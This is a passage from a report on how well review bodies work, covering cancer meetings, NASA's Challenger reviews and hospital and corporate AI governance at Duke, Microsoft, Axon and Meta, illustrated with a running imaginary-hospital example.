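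Kočo and colleagues doubt that a randomised trial is feasible, because many doctors would think it unethical to deny a patient a meeting. That objection is weaker for early, routine cases, since several studies found that meetings mainly helped patients with advanced disease. A hospital could fairly assign early, routine cases randomly to either a full discussion or a standard treatment plan. The savings might be considerable, since one British hospital estimated that its colorectal meetings cost £162,734 a year.

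Practical failures may also hide some of the benefit. Schweiger and colleagues describe meetings that key specialists didn't attend, and recommendations that doctors later changed outside the meeting. In one study, the team had to discuss more than a third of cases again because information was missing. In another, busy centres had little time for discussion, surgeons contributed less, and fewer patients with ovarian cancer had surgery. The hospital's oversight team would face similar problems if its kidney specialist kept missing meetings or the supplier's test results arrived late.

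### How formal review came to accept the Challenger's faults

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of how NASA came to approve the flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the usual explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules, and calls the launch a mistake.

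NASA had a formal launch gate, the Flight Readiness Review, and the O-rings had gone through it many times. Engineers had seen damage to the rings on earlier flights, which the original design did not allow for. They added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that a second ring had stopped the gas each time, and that NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. In the same report, Vaughan says officials "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

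Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, it happened through the reviews themselves. When damage was worse than engineers had expected but the crew still came home, the reviewers recorded the damage as understood and tolerable, and the next review started from that new standard. By January 1986, the engineers who feared the cold weather were arguing against a long record of approvals, and they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

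The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before that launch were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the calculation the hospital uses for clean samples of drafts, they rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 with that of Challenger in 1986 and describes the same pattern in both. Something unexpected happened on every mission, so engineers didn't see O-ring damage or falling foam as a sign of danger. NASA also treated the shuttle as a working vehicle when it was still experimental.

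Vaughan's historical account of two disasters can't show how often reviews go wrong in this way. Engineers routinely accept small departures from a design, usually without harm, and those decisions are rarely written about. Her account does show in detail how people can follow every step of a review and make it less safe each time.

The hospital could do the same with its catch rate. The board required clinicians to catch at least 60% of missing warnings, and they caught only 48%. Suppose the directors had then lowered the minimum to 45% because no patient had been hurt. If the next result had been 44%, it would have looked like a narrow miss, although it was 16 points below the original minimum. To prevent this, every report could show the original limit beside the current one, and the board could refuse to relax a limit just because nobody has been injured yet.

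### How closely these cases resemble language model review

An ethics committee does much the same job as the oversight team does before launch. People from different fields read a written proposal and can reject it. But the committee often hears little about what happens after it approves a proposal, while the hospital's team reads sent replies every month.

Conference reviewers choose roughly the best quarter of the papers, so a sound paper can lose to a better one. The hospital has a different task because it can approve every tool that meets its limits. Its decisions should be more consistent if it sets those limits in numbers. A cancer meeting considers one patient at a time, so it is more like a clinician checking a draft than like the oversight team.

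Bank risk managers are the closest match to a team overseeing a model after launch. They set limits, monitor a system that keeps running and challenge colleagues who gain from taking risks. But a bank may wait ten years for a crisis that tests its controls. The hospital produces 10,000 drafts a month and can plant errors among them, so it could find out within a few months whether its review catches more of the planted errors.

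The shuttle resembled a language model in that its engineers couldn't fully predict how it would behave, and its managers were under pressure to run it as a routine service. The hospital can recover more easily, because it can switch off a drafting tool in the middle of the day and go back to writing replies by hand.

| Body | Outcome measured | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committees | Consistency and content of reviews | Boards reached very different decisions on the same study; half of the reviews Lidz and colleagues recorded did not compare risks and benefits | Moderate for inconsistency; none of the 43 studies in the 2011 review tested protection of participants |
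| NeurIPS committees | Agreement on the same papers | Disagreement on 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021 | Strong for consistency; weak for correctness |
| Bank risk management, in Ellul and Yerramilli | Extreme share-price losses, bad loans, profits | Better results where risk managers and board committees were stronger | Moderate for a link; weak for cause |
| Compulsory bank risk committees, in Balasubramanyan and colleagues and Stulz and colleagues | Share-price volatility, bad loans and other measures of risk | No reduction in risk | Moderate |
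| Cancer meetings | Changes to treatment plans | 1.6% to 58% of plans changed | Weak; many changes, of unknown value |
| Cancer meetings | Survival | Higher in 12 studies, no significant difference in 3 | Weak; Glasgow is the best case, and the one trial was too small |
| NASA's Flight Readiness Review | How reviewers treated warning signs | Reviewers came to accept repeated damage | Detailed history of how it happened; no evidence of how often |

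## How well have AI review bodies worked inside organisations?

Surveys show that many organisations now have a group that reviews AI, and case records show that some of these groups have changed or stopped particular products. Nobody has shown that organisations with such a group do less harm than similar organisations without one.

### How common are they?

*Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2024 survey of leaders at US institutions that receive federal money to turn medical research into treatments. Of the 64 institutions invited, 36 completed the survey. Of those 36, 28 had a formal committee or task force for generative AI, and 22 said they made decisions about adopting it from the top down. Because 28 of the invited institutions did not complete the survey, the top-down share of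 all 64 could be anywhere from 34% to 78%.

Seven of the 36 institutions had not evaluated their deployed models. Some may have had nothing in use yet, since 27 institutions were still experimenting. Half had tested for hallucinations. Senior leaders took part in decisions far more often than nurses or patients, and institutions without a committee didn't involve patients at all. Sixteen institutions had become more efficient, but none reported better outcomes for patients.

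Larger surveys cover hospitals in general. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed answers to the American Hospital Association's technology survey. According to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*, a committee or task force evaluated predictive AI at 66% of hospitals in 2024 and department heads did so at 60%, which means many hospitals used both. Hospitals also reported testing for accuracy (82%), testing for bias (74%) and monitoring after launch (79%). All these figures are self-reported. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, however, calls the limited testing of models on hospitals' own data a notable gap.

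Predictive AI estimates risks, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, and hospitals have used it for decades. Generative AI has spread much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. At 42% of hospitals it wrote messages for the patient portal, as it does at the imaginary hospital, and 77% of those hospitals relied solely on their records supplier for the tool. The study didn't measure who reviews these tools, so the best national figures on governance are for predictive AI, which is older and more predictable.

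Board oversight has become common at large Canadian firms, with IVADO putting the figure at 87%. By contrast, IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 63% of the organisations it covered, all of which had suffered a breach, had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only about a third regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without approval. A policy that requires approval can't do much about unapproved tools if nobody checks for them. IBM's figures may overstate the problem, because it sells security and governance products and organisations with a breach may be worse run than most.

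### Faults that reviewers found at Duke

The most detailed recent record of a hospital review comes from Duke University's health system and concerns Scout, a language model that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 months in which 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. The researchers work at the institute that built Scout, but they describe several of its faults.

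In April 2026, clinicians testing an instruction that had Scout draft discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone familiar with the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. The institute changed the instruction so that Scout copied medication details word for word and did no arithmetic. No summary with the error had entered a patient's chart. By June the institute had put the same rule into Scout's standing instructions, which extended it to everyone who used Scout, including clinicians who typed their own questions about doses.

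This is good evidence that review changed a product, and the review probably prevented some harm. How much is unknown, because clinicians might have caught some of the wrong doses themselves, and Yeh and colleagues didn't study patients' outcomes.

A security review from January to April 2026 also found that an early version of Scout relied entirely on the records system to control who could see which patient's records, and that people outside the project couldn't independently verify its logs. The institute fixed both problems before it opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July. But clinicians were already using Scout on real records under a research protocol when the review began, and the institute kept adding users during the review. A hospital that reports "security approval before launch" should therefore say whether it means before first use or before wide release.

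Duke also has approval requirements for instructions that clinicians save and reuse, and these become stricter as more people use an instruction. A clinician can use her own saved instruction without further evidence if she checks each result. To share it with up to about five people, a team needs a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases. To share it with up to about 20 people, the team needs at least 30 evaluated runs. Use across the health system requires approval from the central governance body, with automated checks afterwards.

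By August 2026, two of 752 saved instructions had reached the highest level. Most of the other 750 were for one person or a small group, so they weren't necessarily unsafe. But the thresholds are low, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them. If each of five cases either passes or fails, an instruction that fails one time in five would still pass all five about a third of the time.

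The ladder also covers only part of what people do with Scout. Saved instructions accounted for 19% of tasks, and another 27% used instructions that people repeated across patients without saving. A clinician could therefore apply the same faulty instruction to hundreds of patients and never reach the first rung. The imaginary hospital's oversight team would face this problem if it let clinicians write their own instructions for the drafting tool. The team could search the logs each month for repeated text and review the most common examples.

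### Did the review cause the improvement?

A supplier's study shows how easily a review process can get credit for results that something else produced. Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe, software that listens to the conversation in a medical visit and turns it into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by Canvas staff and several outside clinicians, describes a continuous process in which clinicians report problems, engineers propose changes, and each change has to pass a test before release.

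Over three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of the feedback, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Some of the repairs were useful. After the software recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, the engineers rewrote its instructions so that it would tell speakers apart, and switched to a better speech-recognition model. But there were only 107 pieces of feedback, and a falling share of error reports is weak evidence that the software made fewer errors.

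The company's own tests allow a better comparison. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing marking guides for 823 cases, which the company used to score seven versions of the software. The first four versions, which included changes to instructions and structure, all had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer language models, and its median score was about 95%. The lower quartile rose even more, from between 50% and 58% to 81%.

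Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more to the gains than the other changes did. The company still learned from the process which version to release, and some repairs may have fixed rare errors that barely affect a median. An oversight team that reports fewer errors after its first year should check whether the supplier changed the model during that year. If it did, the team can run last year's model and this year's on the same set of old messages to see how much of the improvement came from the model.

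### Why hospitals rarely count the harm

Hospitals already collect reports of injuries and near misses, which could in principle show whether AI review works. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), by researchers from Duke, explains why these reports miss much of the harm from AI. Patients and families are often the first to notice a problem, but they usually can't see that a model was involved. Staff may not know either, particularly when a supplier adds AI to software the staff have used for years. At the imaginary hospital, a patient who received a wrong dose would probably complain about a careless doctor.

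Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone ticks it, a clinician from the AI governance team joins the usual investigation, records the cause and severity, and follows the repair. Dashboards track incidents by tool, place and severity, adjusted for how much people use each tool. Joyce and colleagues give no incident counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate has gone down. The reported rate might well rise at first as staff learn to use the flag.

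Few hospital committees publish their refusals. The University of Wisconsin's committee is an exception, but its scope was limited. According to Liao and colleagues, it didn't review models without a clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay, and it didn't necessarily review AI inside approved medical devices that the hospital couldn't modify.

The number of tools is another difficulty. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that CommonSpirit, a large American hospital chain, tracks 260 active AI tools on its governance dashboard. If each needed 55 hours of work a month, as the imaginary hospital's drafting tool does, the chain would need about 90 full-time reviewers. Most of the tools are presumably less risky, and a chain of that size has to give many of them only a light review, so a tool's presence on the dashboard is little evidence of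 how closely anyone has examined it.

### What responsible-AI staff say gets in the way

In three interview studies, researchers asked people inside technology companies why their work so often failed to change products. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to work within their colleagues' assumptions. Engineers trusted talented people like themselves to settle ethical questions, companies looked for a technical fix such as a tool or a checklist, and ethics had to fit what the market would reward. A checklist is much easier to introduce in such a company than a recommendation to give up a profitable product.

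Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and said it was often unclear who was accountable. Incentives were also a problem because companies rewarded people for shipping products. Interviewees wanted clear responsibility, credit for this work in performance reviews, and review that started early enough to affect a product's design.

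*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They faced three obstacles: companies put launch dates first, measured success by numbers that ethics didn't easily fit, and reorganised often, which broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on to get things done. Staff who raised concerns also took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds, because colleagues might blame them for delaying a launch.

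The interviewees had taken these jobs and agreed to talk about them, so the studies can't show how often review fails. Product managers might have described the same disputes very differently. But the interviewees described similar incentives, and their accounts resemble OpenAI's handling of its testers' doubts in 2025. At the imaginary hospital, the outpatient director can show that the tool saved 50 hours, while the nurse who objects can't show that she prevented an injury. Counting the planted errors that clinicians miss gives her a figure to cite as well.

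### Decoupling, and how to detect it

Ali and colleagues describe what their interviewees reported as "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate to avoid interference. A company with a decoupled AI committee has a charter and regular meetings, but its engineers launch products much as they would without the committee. This can happen without bad faith. For example, a department may bypass the committee because the form takes a week and its clinic opens sooner than that.

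An outsider with access to the organisation's records can look for decoupling by comparing what the policy requires with the traces people leave in their ordinary work.

| Policy | Records to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI tool needs approval | List of approved tools, software purchases, network logs | Tools in use that aren't on the list |
| Approval comes before launch | Dates of both for the last 20 launches | Approvals dated on or after launch day |
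| The team can refuse or change a proposal | First and final versions of each proposal | A year in which only the wording changed |
| Departments must meet the team's conditions | Deadlines and completion dates | Repeated extensions |
| A clinician reads every draft | Length of each draft and time it was open | Long drafts sent within a few seconds |

None of these signs is conclusive, so the outsider should also ask a few engineers and nurses when a review last delayed something.

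Oskrochi and colleagues used a simple version of this method when they asked NHS organisations how many of their digital tools had the required safety reports. The method works only for tools the organisation knows about. Health system leaders told DHInsights that AI also arrives inside products no one thinks to govern, while the committee sees only what comes through formal channels. The first row of the table is therefore the most important.

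Outsiders without access to internal records can learn much less. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires. The low numbers may reflect widespread disregard of the law, or many employers may have concluded that it didn't cover their software, which they largely decide for themselves. Without a public list of the tools each employer uses, outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking the law.

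### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tried a form of review, the Ethics and Society Review, that is hard to bypass because researchers don't receive their grant money until they complete it. It considers risks to people outside the study, such as a government later misusing a surveillance method, while ordinary research ethics committees mostly consider risks to participants. Grant applicants describe these risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from different fields then reads the statement and can ask for changes.

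Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped to create the review, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). That year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All of them were willing to submit future projects to it (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%).

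Judging by the width of those intervals, only about 26 people responded. The 58% is also the researchers' own opinion, and a project could change without becoming safer. Everyone's willingness to return doesn't show that the review was rigorous, because researchers would also happily return to a panel that asked for very little. There was no comparison group. Stanford could create one by including some plans that researchers had revised without the panel's comments. Outside experts could then rate the risks of each plan before and after revision, without being told which version they were reading.

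The study shows that a funder can make review compulsory without turning researchers against it. The imaginary hospital could also make review compulsory if its IT department refused to connect unapproved models.

### What Microsoft's case counts leave out

Microsoft has published more than most companies about its internal reviews of sensitive uses, meaning projects that could seriously harm people. By its count, it averaged about 11 reviews a month in the 18 months from July 2019. In its 2024 transparency report, it reported over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023, or 25 a month. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. Its count for the year to June 2026 averages about 38 a month.

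These figures show that people use the process, but they may only reflect growth in the number of AI products. The counts also aren't strictly comparable, since a submission may not lead to a full review. More importantly, they don't include how many proposals later caused harm or how many Microsoft refused or changed, so they would be the same if the company had approved every proposal unaltered.

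Evidence that the reviews changed decisions comes from individual cases. In 2018 Eric Horvitz said that recommendations from Aether, Microsoft's ethics committee, had led the company to cut off "significant sales" and add limits on use to other contracts. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it had refused to supply face recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras. The company feared that the software would wrongly single out women and minorities because it had been trained mostly on white men. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew general access to software meant to read people's emotions from their faces.

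Microsoft lost some business in all three examples, which makes them better evidence than a count. But the company chose which cases to publicise. It could publish a yearly table of approvals, conditions, refusals and withdrawals without naming any customer, so readers could judge whether these cases were typical.

### Two outside boards

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before its first meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had resigned. Google said the council couldn't function as intended. The council never advised on a product, so its failure isn't evidence about the quality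 of outside advice. It shows that a company should settle how it chooses members, and consult its own staff about them, before it announces names. Google's internal reviews continued. In late 2018 the company had reported more than 100 of them and said it was holding back a general-purpose face-recognition service.

Axon's board lasted much longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Axon paused the project within days, amid public criticism, and nine board members announced their resignations just afterwards.

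The board's objections alone had not stopped the announcement, and publicity probably did more than the vote. Axon then set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. The old board's best-known success had depended on Axon continuing to agree with it. Axon's change of mind wasn't necessarily wrong, since face recognition had improved since 2019 and the company presented the trial as early research.

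A hospital that appoints an outside panel could avoid part of this problem by promising to publish the panel's advice, and to publish its reasons if it departs from that advice, even years later.

### Meta's plan to automate reviews

For years, people at Meta reviewed new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch for risks to privacy, young users and society. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. A person would review the project only in some cases, such as when it involved new risks or the team asked for a human review.

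Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, audit them, and keep human experts for new and complicated ones. It also said teams would get answers faster. The argument has some merit, because software applies rules consistently, and reviewers who no longer have to read thousands of trivial changes have more time for dangerous ones. Human review can also fail, as Meta's approval of its chatbot standards shows.

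Critics doubted that the boundary would hold. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that companies don't mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would increase risks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. The cuts left fewer people to notice any mistakes the software made.

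The weak point of automated review is the questionnaire, because the review relies entirely on what the product team writes, and the team wants to launch. An engineer who doesn't realise that a new recommendation feature will show teenagers' accounts to strangers will honestly answer that it poses no special risk to children. An experienced human reviewer might uncover the risk by asking a question that isn't on the form.

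Audits can measure how often automated assessments wrongly approve a product. Suppose a company makes 10,000 assessments a year and automates 9,000. If human experts re-examine 300 randomly chosen automated approvals and find nothing seriously wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, which could still mean up to 90 bad approvals a year. The experts would have to investigate each product themselves, because rereading the product team's answers would only repeat its mistakes. Meta told NPR about its audits but gave no results.
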